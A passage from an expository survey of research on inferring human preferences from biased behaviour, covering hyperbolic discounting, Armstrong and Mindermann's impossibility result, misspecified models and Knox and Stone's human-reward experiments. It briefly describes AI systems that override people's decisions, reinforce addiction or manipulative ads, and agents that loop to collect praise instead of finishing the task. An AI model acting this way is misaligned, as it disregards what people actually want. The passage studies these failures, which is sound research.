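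In one case, the learner observed three trips. The agent ate at the donut store on two of them and took a longer route to eat at the cafe on the other. The learner put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59 (±0.05). A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency favoured the donut store and could explain the cafe trip only as noise. The probability rose above 0.59 when the researchers gave very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability, because a detour is probably planned if people seldom wander at random.

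A probability of 0.59 is a modest conclusion, which seems right for evidence from three meals. It also depends on Evans and colleagues' decision to count the agent as preferring whichever place has more total utility, without discounting. Their decision gives the agent's evaluation when planning from a distance priority over its evaluation at the door, and no amount of data could settle whether that is right. Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule would leave the cafe and the donuts unranked, since the agent chose each of them at some point. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model explains why someone gives in, but calling that a mistake requires a further judgement about which of their evaluations should count.

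### Do people reason the same way?

Evans and colleagues tested whether the learner's conclusions matched those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the agent liked the cafe, then a map of either the late turn into the donut store or the detour. They knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations, and gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for the late turn and to avoiding temptation for the detour.

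Judges were less inclined to think of temptation when they had less background. In another experiment, 31 people explained the late turn and 40 explained the detour in their own words. They saw no earlier trips and weren't told that the agent knew what was open. False beliefs and ordinary preferences scored above time inconsistency. For example, the agent might not have known about the nearer donut store, or might have walked towards the noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation were the same as the judges', so its uncertainty also roughly matched theirs.

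For the three trips, 54% of 50 judges (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the cafe. That is close to the model's 59%, but the range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people draw the same conclusion as the model. It does suggest that they don't simply count meals, since someone who did would have chosen the donuts.

The model's agreement with human judges cannot show that either was right, because a figure on a map has no preferences. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that finding another standard is a priority for later work. The judges may also be relying on a shared belief that people ought to want vegetarian food and are tempted by donuts. If the places had been a library and a cinema, it would be less obvious which one was the temptation.

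### Simulations in which the answer is known

Researchers can check inferred preferences properly if they write the reward function themselves and simulate someone who acts on it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. They inferred the rewards from the simulated behaviour, planned the best route for them, and measured what share of the maximum true reward that route collected.

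For simulated hyperbolic discounters whose choices were also noisy, a learner that assumed perfect choices collected about 52% of the available reward, while one that assumed Boltzmann rationality collected 75% to 77%. The researchers also trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned, giving it the true rewards for 7,000 tasks. The network then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks and collected 98% to 99%. So a learner can infer what someone wants even when they give in to temptation, if it has an accurate model of how that person plans.

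Those 7,000 tasks would be hard to get for a real person, because somebody would already have to know what the person wanted in each of thousands of decisions. When Shah and colleagues withheld the true rewards, started the network as a near-perfect planner, and let it learn rewards and planning together, the figure fell to 76% or 77%, about the same as for the Boltzmann assumption.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with one bias at a time, including several kinds of short-sightedness. A learner that treated these people's mistakes as random could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about their preferences. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

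They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever speed they preferred, so the learner learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. Watching that driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues also tested small random environments, where hyperbolic discounting and all but one of the other biases revealed more than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths of the bias. The detour around the donut store may be informative for a similar reason, because someone immune to temptation would have no reason to take it.

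Inferring preferences this way requires assuming roughly the right bias, and hyperbolic discounting is not the only reason people fail to follow through. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Making no assumptions about how people plan is even worse, because any behaviour can then be explained by any preferences combined with some bias.

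### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with none of these problems may still be unable to tell what the gym customer should do. This holds even if the learner has data from an unlimited number of visits and correctly models the customer as naive, discounting hyperbolically with k = 1 and making Boltzmann errors at a known rate.

They start with a Boltzmann version of each way of planning, where Q depends on the planner. For a resolute person, Q uses delays measured from the start. For a naive person, Q uses delays measured from the present, together with the assumption that the person will follow the plan that looks best now. For a sophisticated person, Q also uses delays measured from the present, but with an accurate prediction of what the person will do later.

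The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences in Q between the actions available in a state, so changing the rewards without changing those differences has no effect on behaviour. In the gym example, even a large change to the rewards can meet this condition. The customer with the original rewards benefits greatly from exercise. Another possible customer behaves the same way but gets no benefit from exercise, finds it slightly unpleasant and enjoys buying memberships.

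| | Benefits from exercise | Enjoys buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| At reception: buying compared with going home | 1 | 1 |
| After buying: exercising compared with going home | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The two customers buy memberships equally often and exercise equally often, so an observer could not tell them apart even after a million visits. But a patient adviser should urge only one of them to exercise.

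The changes between the columns are chosen to cancel out under the person's own discounting. Moving from the left column to the right makes exercising better by 15 and the reward afterwards worse by 30. After the purchase, the person gives the later reward a weight of one half, so the loss counts as 15 and cancels the gain. With γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.9, so the loss counts as 27 and outweighs the gain.

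Skalse and Abate's proof uses the same idea in a general form. Suppose a person can stop now or follow a longer path. The reward for stopping is raised by x, and a reward t steps along the path is raised by x divided by d₁(t), the weight the person gives to that delay. Both options improve by x for the person, so their behaviour stays the same. But for an adviser who gives the delay a different weight, d₂(t), the path improves by x · d₂(t)/d₁(t). Making x large enough, or negative enough, can therefore reverse which option the adviser should recommend.

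One version of the theorem assumes only that the two sets of weights differ at some delay that can arise, and constructs an environment in which the problem occurs. Another applies to nearly every environment in which episodes have a fixed maximum length, as long as the weights differ at the first step. Neither version requires hyperbolic discounting. The problem also arises if a person discounts exponentially at γ = 0.5 and an adviser plans for them at γ = 0.9. An adviser can avoid the problem with any exponential discounter by adopting that person's γ. But an adviser who wants a consistent plan for a hyperbolic discounter has to use different weights from theirs, so the mismatch is unavoidable.

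The theorem concerns what behaviour alone can establish, and does not imply that a learner must pick the wrong customer. A learner could start with the knowledge that exercise improves health, which is a reason to doubt the right-hand column. But it would then be relying on medicine to decide what the customer wants, and medicine is better evidence about the customer's long-run interest than about their reflective preference.

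### Procrastinators and people waiting for a better day

Economists face the same problem when they try to measure impatience from people's recorded choices. They often use a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting, in which a present-bias factor reduces the value of everything after the present once, and an ordinary discount factor reduces it further for each period of delay. A present-bias factor of 1 means no bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any values of the two factors, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly.

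Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming that some circumstance affects the future without affecting how good an option is today. For example, a sale that starts next week gives shoppers a reason to wait but makes today's purchase no less pleasant. With two such assumptions, only a limited number of values for the factors fit the data, and Abbring and colleagues find that there is usually a single answer in principle. In practice, the two factors have nearly the same effect in the equations, so even good data give a much more precise estimate of their product than of either one. An economist could know how much less someone cares about next week than about today, but not whether the cause was present bias or ordinary impatience.

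Leaving a task until the last minute does not by itself show that someone gave in to temptation. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) examines tasks such as filing a tax return, whose difficulty varies from day to day. Someone with no present bias may also put off the task in the hope of an easier day, and becomes more likely to do it as the deadline nears because fewer chances of an easier day remain. Even an economist who knew the exact probability of the person finishing on each day could not rule out this explanation without assuming something about how the difficulty varies. In one example, the person had no present bias (a factor of 1), but an economist who assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of difficulty, with the right average and spread, would estimate a factor of anywhere from 0.561 to 0.819.

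Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for plan reversals and for people who pay to restrict their own future options, like the person who locks their phone at nine. That would be good evidence about sophisticated people, but naive people don't expect to give in, so they see no need for a lock. Heidhues and Strack also show that if a task is as likely to be easy on one day as on any other, even a sophisticated procrastinator would not pay for an earlier deadline, because it takes away the chance of an easier day. The absence of a lock is therefore weak evidence that someone has no problem with temptation.

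They found it more promising to ask people each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. In their example, five days of answers gave almost no useful information about present bias, but 20 days gave a tight estimate. This requires many questions about a single tax return, and the example assumes perfect data and a known long-term discount factor.

### Helping someone reach a goal that is already known

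A simulated assistant can do better by treating a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, studied an AI system that nudges a person towards a goal, such as doing their physical therapy, when they might choose a distraction such as television. Each nudge makes the person more patient for one step. The system has to predict when the person would otherwise give in, and it loses points for unnecessary nudges.

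Moore and colleagues propose modelling a person who has hyperbolic parameter k as an exponential discounter with γ = 1/(1 + k). For k = 1, the exponential weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, while the person's actual weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The two agree on the first step, but after that the exponential model understates how much the person cares about a distant goal. The model therefore predicts every case in which the person would give in to a nearer distraction. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the system never misses a nudge that the person needs, though it may send unnecessary ones. These assumptions include predictable environments and nudges that the system treats as fully effective.

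They then tested the system in 1,000 random environments, where the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters with some noise in their choices. When the system had to learn where each action led, the exponential model earned more than the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model better predicted how much people valued their options, but its mistakes led to more missed nudges. When the researchers told the system where each action led, the hyperbolic model did as well as a system with perfect knowledge. The exponential model's advantage therefore came from coping better with an unfamiliar environment and from erring towards the less harmful mistake.

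The researchers chose the preferences in advance instead of finding out what anyone wanted, setting the value of the goal at 1 and the distraction between 0.1 and 0.5. They also supplied k, which a real system would have to estimate, perhaps from a questionnaire. They left plan reversals out of the model, and they leave open whether a well-chosen exponential rate would also suffice for inverse reinforcement learning.

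The gym example gives a reason for doubt. With γ = 0.5, the exponential model correctly predicts that someone who has just bought a membership will go home, since exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. But it assigns the plan to buy and exercise a value of −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so it predicts that nobody with these rewards would buy a membership. A learner that used the same γ to infer preferences from the purchase would again conclude that the customer likes buying memberships.

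## Can behaviour alone show which choices are mistakes?

A learner that models the gym customer as a naive hyperbolic discounter is given an account of how the customer goes wrong. A more ambitious design would have the learner infer from behaviour alone both what people want and where they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer both.

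### One habit, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy for acting, written p(R). The planner includes all of the person's biases and blind spots. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. The learner in their proof already knows that policy perfectly, so it can predict every action.

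Suppose someone in bed at eleven can scroll or sleep, and scrolls every night. At least four pairs are compatible with that:

| Explanation | Reward for scrolling | Reward for sleeping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented scroller | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perfectly bad planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Scrolls whatever the rewards are |
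| Tempted sleeper | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward, unless a phone is within reach |

An assistant should give the phone to the contented scroller and take it away from the perfectly bad planner and the tempted sleeper. It has no reason to do either for the creature of habit.

The perfectly bad planner's rewards are the contented scroller's with the signs reversed, and the same reversal works for anyone's behaviour. The negative of a planner p, written −p, does what p would do if the person wanted the opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel out. If a planner and a reward function together explain someone's behaviour, their negatives explain it equally well. Any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, since the planner could be one that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

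Watching the person in more situations does not help the learner tell which choices are mistakes. If they also lock the phone at nine and then override the lock, the learner can explain both choices by adding a reward for each to its model of what the person wants.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For instance, doubling all the rewards changes no decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity that data from one environment cannot resolve, however rich, because adding a bonus for entering a state and an equivalent penalty for leaving it affects no choice. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can make the learned rewards work in new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. This helps when the learner already knows how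 people choose.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the countless theories that fit their data, but the same rule may not lead a learner to reject the perfectly bad planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the rewards, and by that measure the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

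This is because a few extra lines can turn any explanation into an absurd one. We can run the shortest program for the tempted sleeper to predict what the person does, give a reward of 1 to whatever it predicts and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The new program predicts the same behaviour but counts none of it as a mistake. Even if the tempted sleeper's program were the shortest of all, the new one would be only slightly longer, so preferring short programs would hardly help us choose between them. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds little more than two minus signs.

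Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include how much the digits added to each price, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats every price as what the person wanted to pay needs only the prices. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

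The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true explanation, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Limiting the complexity of the rewards alone or the planner alone doesn't help either, because the creature of habit has the simplest possible rewards and the contented scroller has one of the simplest planners.

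### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could deduce these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. One example is that people rarely try to fail, which rules out the perfectly bad planner. Another is that your social security number has no bearing on what a box of chocolates is worth to you. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, as is Evans and colleagues' decision to rank the cafe and the donut store by their total utility.

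The least controversial assumptions do little to show which choices are mistakes. Assuming that people try to succeed doesn't help the learner choose between the contented scroller and the tempted sleeper, because both are trying. If it assumes that people are nearly rational, it will favour the contented scroller, who makes no mistakes. To favour the tempted sleeper, it needs a more specific assumption that some people would reject, such as that a plan made at nine counts for more than an impulse at eleven. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

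A wrong assumption can also give a system a reason to interfere. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert. A system that assumes they are still choosing rationally will conclude that they like the product and show them more such adverts. A system that treats the purchase as a mistake avoids that error, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system maximising the rewards of someone it considers irrational can gain by taking the decision away from them.

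Evidence about *how* someone decides may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong poker hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, though the goals are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she had, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that probability, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

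### A complete record of someone's choices

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, but considers it far from solved.

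A system that copied the table would perform exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to depart from the table, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to know where. Suppose the person runs a struggling company, underestimates costs and keeps employees who have worked there for decades. The system might correct the cost estimates and keep the employees, or treat the loyalty as the error and fire them. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect.

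Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors is good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but it probably would not be for designing a city. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

### Mistakes about options, information and plans

Real learners have much less data than this, and they can also misunderstand the person's situation. In *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe how such misunderstandings lead to false conclusions about the person's values.

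A learner may be wrong about the person's options. If it thinks someone could cycle to work when they don't own a bicycle, it may conclude that they hate cycling. What counts as a choice may also be unclear. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has revealed anything about their values. Errors about options are not always harmful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research in which the effect on performance varied drastically with the type of error, and some types did no damage.

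The learner may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works, so the learner cannot simply work out the person's beliefs from what they do. This is a common problem with immediate feedback. If someone gives mortgage advice a thumbs-up, a learner that assumes they know how the mortgage will turn out will infer that they want that outcome, even if they were hoping for a different one.

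Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal, but slightly misrepresents how the work leads to it, could score lower. Choosing the more accurate model would then give the wrong account of what the person wants. The error would become obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the model predicted that the person would ignore it. This mistake is easy to make with internet companies' records, which may show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that the reading was for.

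Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, another Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and waited until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

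Better predictions would not solve every case. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a theory could accurately predict a smoker's behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations and still be wrong that the smoker values smoking.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues also tested their planner-learning network on 12 kinds of simulated people, half of them with Boltzmann noise. Besides hyperbolic discounters, these included perfect planners, people who looked only a few steps ahead, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. The learner could assume that each kind planned in the same way across similar tasks.

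| Learner's starting point | Share of the available reward, averaged over the 12 kinds |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

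The learner that started from nothing predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 71.1% of a naive hyperbolic discounter's actions, while the other learners in the table predicted between 59% and 62%. But it learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Its share of the reward was 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that the network had learned to predict actions without using the rewards, much like the planner in the creature-of-habit explanation.

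The more successful versions relied on more than behaviour. The known rewards were a different kind of data, and the near-perfect starting point was a normative assumption. Even with these additions, the network planned imperfectly. For simulated people who chose perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the available reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, with the networks they had in 2019, this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

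### How much small errors matter

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely accurate, and examines whether a mostly accurate one is enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, in the worst case, a model of someone choosing from a continuous range of actions can be almost exactly right in every situation while the rewards inferred from it are badly wrong.

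In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the person's taste is also a number in that range. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers a taste near 1. The person's taste is actually near 0, but people with that taste greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the learner's model of how people choose has negligible overall error. The researchers consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the choices the learner happens to observe.

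They also proved a more encouraging result for behaviour that changes smoothly as rewards change:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The constant c is larger when the choices distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Roughly, the smoothness condition means that once raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further will not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze where this condition fails.

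For short-sighted people, they limit the model's error further. If there are |A| actions, no reward is larger than R_max in size, the learner assumes a discount factor of γ and the person's is γ\*, then

model error ≤ 2|A| · R_max · |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.5, the formula's limit on the error is 32. On the same scale, the difference between someone who always picks the same option and a model that gives each option a 50% chance is only 0.69. Even if the true factor were 0.89, the limit would be about 3.6. So the formula guarantees that the error will vanish as the learner's estimate of someone's patience improves, but it guarantees little when the estimate is merely close.

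In their experiments, the errors were more manageable. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted and tended to stop at a small reward instead of crossing dangerous ground for a larger one. As the learner's model of the people became less accurate, the error in the rewards it inferred grew, but more slowly. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimates of the pad's position improved as the researchers made its model less like a near-perfect pilot and more like the real players.

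Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the rewards. Part of the difference is that Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a single reward function, and in the lander game only one number was unknown. The assumed model also matters. In earlier work that the survey summarises, Skalse and Abate found that a learner that assumes perfect choices cannot tolerate any error in that assumption, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate a range of errors.

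Even the encouraging result depends on outside knowledge. Hong and colleagues could measure a model's error in predicting what people do *given their true rewards* because they knew where the landing pad was. Someone with only a record of behaviour cannot calculate that error, so they would not know whether a change to the model had made it better or worse. Accuracy at predicting actions is no substitute, as the 2.6% result shows.

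### Why known mistakes can be informative

A learner that knows how someone goes wrong can learn more from them than from a perfect chooser, as with the driver who planned only three steps ahead. Random errors can also help. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.1 and another prefers it by 3. Both would always take tea if they chose perfectly, but if they choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the first takes tea about 52% of the time and the second about 95%, so their errors reveal how strong each preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour fully reveals their rewards, even though a perfect chooser's behaviour would reveal nothing about them.

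Resisting a known temptation can also show what a person wants on reflection. If a news app knows that a user finds gossip hard to resist, and the user clicks on a dry headline about pensions instead, that click is good evidence that they want to read about pensions.

A learner can have the wrong type of bias in its model, not just the wrong strength, and still benefit from modelling bias. Chan and colleagues simulated people who planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. A learner that wrongly assumed these people discounted the future steeply still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, but it had to be given the information that they were short-sighted in some way.

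### People who are still learning what they like

People's choices are sometimes a poor guide to what they want because they don't yet know themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system records what they watch but not how much they enjoy it.

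Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best genre eventually shrinks to zero. The system can then do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever they watched last. But it can't learn how the viewer feels about the other genres, because someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or may like every genre equally.

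The system can learn more if the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of each genre's reward that converge on the truth. It can then work backwards from how often they choose each genre, with the same calculation as in the scrolling example.

In an invented example with β = 1, the viewer spreads their first 50 films evenly over thrillers, comedies and documentaries, then settles on 60%, 30% and 10%. The true gap between thrillers and documentaries is ln 6, or about 1.79. The system estimates it at only 0.77 after 100 films, but at 1.66 after 1,000. The researchers prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns quickly enough and keeps trying every genre.

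More data does remove the distortion here, because the researchers assume that experience corrects the viewer's mistakes. That assumption is plausible for films, which people can judge by the end, but less so for someone who still scrolls on 80% of nights after three hundred tired mornings. The system would take that 80% as their settled preference and again conclude that scrolling is worth 1.39 more than sleep. The results are also purely mathematical, and the researchers acknowledge that their model does not capture the limits of human rationality.

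### What another million clicks would add

Random slips average out as immediate feedback accumulates, and mistakes from inexperience fade if people learn from the consequences. But a consistent pull towards the tempting option persists, because it affects new feedback as much as old. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of someone who wants to be free of an addiction but dislikes being told to stop. Their ratings in the moment could train an assistant to reinforce the addiction.

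Dragan recommends that a learner stay uncertain about what people want to avoid coincidental patterns in the data, but warns that this does not help when feedback is systematically biased. Suppose a learner considers the tempted sleeper three times as likely as the contented scroller, and both explanations predict scrolling on 80% of nights. Each night's behaviour is equally probable under both, so after a million nights the learner will still consider the tempted sleeper three times as likely, purely because it started with that assumption.

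That assumption could come from research on sleep or addiction, or from a language model trained on a lot of text about what people regret. Dragan thinks language models already contain much of the information about what people would object to, but said in 2024 that researchers had no reliable way to turn it into a training target. In one of Dragan's examples, a model's answer to a moral question reversed when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation.

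The alternative is to collect evidence that could distinguish the two explanations. At breakfast, or after thinking it over, the tempted sleeper would probably regret the evening, while the contented scroller would not. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, giving a rating is just another action, so the learner still has to assume something about how ratings relate to what people want. For instance, it would have to decide how far to trust a rating given at breakfast after five hours of sleep.

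## Does feedback say how good this moment is, or how good the future looks?

Suppose a bedroom assistant dims the lights at eleven and the person in bed gives it a thumbs-up. In the earlier example, going to sleep had a reward of 0, so this feedback, though immediate, must reflect the person's forecast of a rested day rather than how pleasant it is to lie in the dark.

This feedback takes the future into account, whereas the feedback in the scrolling example left out too much of it. A learner that treats this feedback as a report on the present would wrongly conclude that lying in a dark room is good in itself. An assistant with that reward function would have a reason to keep the person in bed past noon.

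### Trainers who gave a lot of praise

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied a version of this mistake in software agents trained with their method, TAMER. A person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER credits each press to what the agent did a fraction of a second earlier. It fits a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The agent ignores later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

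Other researchers who trained agents this way had also made them unusually short-sighted. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9, but several projects with human trainers had used 0.7 or 0.75. Knox and Stone suspected that researchers chose such low values because trainers are generous. In an earlier experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when their agents were generally at their worst. Knox and Stone looked at 46 more people, who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and that one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers mostly praised agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

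Generous feedback causes trouble when an agent adds up future rewards and the task ends at a goal. Suppose a trainer gives an average reward of 0.5 per step while the agent goes around a loop. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so the agent does better by circling unless the route to the goal has a return above 50. With γ = 1, the loop's return is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

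They tested the idea on the reward models that 19 people had produced by training the simulated car. New agents learned from each model at various values of γ. With γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible result, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. For every trainer, the agent with γ = 1 never reached the top of the hill, yet it collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with γ = 0.

Those trainers had trained short-sighted agents, and might have used the keys differently with far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people taught a cartoon robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. Each robot had one of five values of γ, and training stopped after the robot had found the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was too large to be explained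 by chance.

Some trainers noticed that praise was backfiring. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer whose robot had a γ of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers produced a reward function with at least one positive circuit.

Trainers' accounts suggest that many of them rewarded the robot for making the moves they wanted. A press of the reward key then meant something like "good move", which is a judgement about where the move leads. The short-sighted robots used that judgement correctly, because they made the move their trainer was most likely to praise. The far-sighted robots treated each press as a reward to accumulate and found a way to collect rewards indefinitely.

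### Making the task continuous

Removing the end of the task can stop the circling without making the robot short-sighted. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 people, but this time the robot went back to the start whenever it found the water, and it treated the task as never ending. Adding the same amount to every reward then raises the return of every policy equally, so a trainer's generosity no longer affects which policy is best. Robots with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* describes their method as the first to learn far-sightedly from rewards given by a person.

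The far-sighted robots also seem to have learned where the water was, not just a list of approved moves. The researchers started each successfully trained robot from ten different cells off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some of the γ = 0.99 robots may also have seen more of the maze during training, which could partly explain their results.

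This success depended on a maze small enough for the robot to plan over all 30 cells at once. In most realistic tasks, software can plan only from its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit on robots with γ = 0.99, the median time to first find the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that generosity was again the cause, because familiar cells had already earned praise while unvisited ones still counted as zero, so the robots stayed in the cells they knew. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical uses and left far-sighted learning to research.

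Asking trainers only to punish would not be a general solution either. It works if reaching the goal is the only way to end the task, because every extra step then loses points. But if the task can also end in failure, and the failure is closer than the goal, an agent that minimizes lost points will head for the failure instead.

### What people compare when they compare two clips

The same uncertainty affects comparisons. The usual formula for pairs of clips compares the total reward inside each one, which researchers call the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available:

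P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, a clip's regret is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the value function. In other words, it's the return that was possible at the start, minus what the clip earned and what is still possible at the end.

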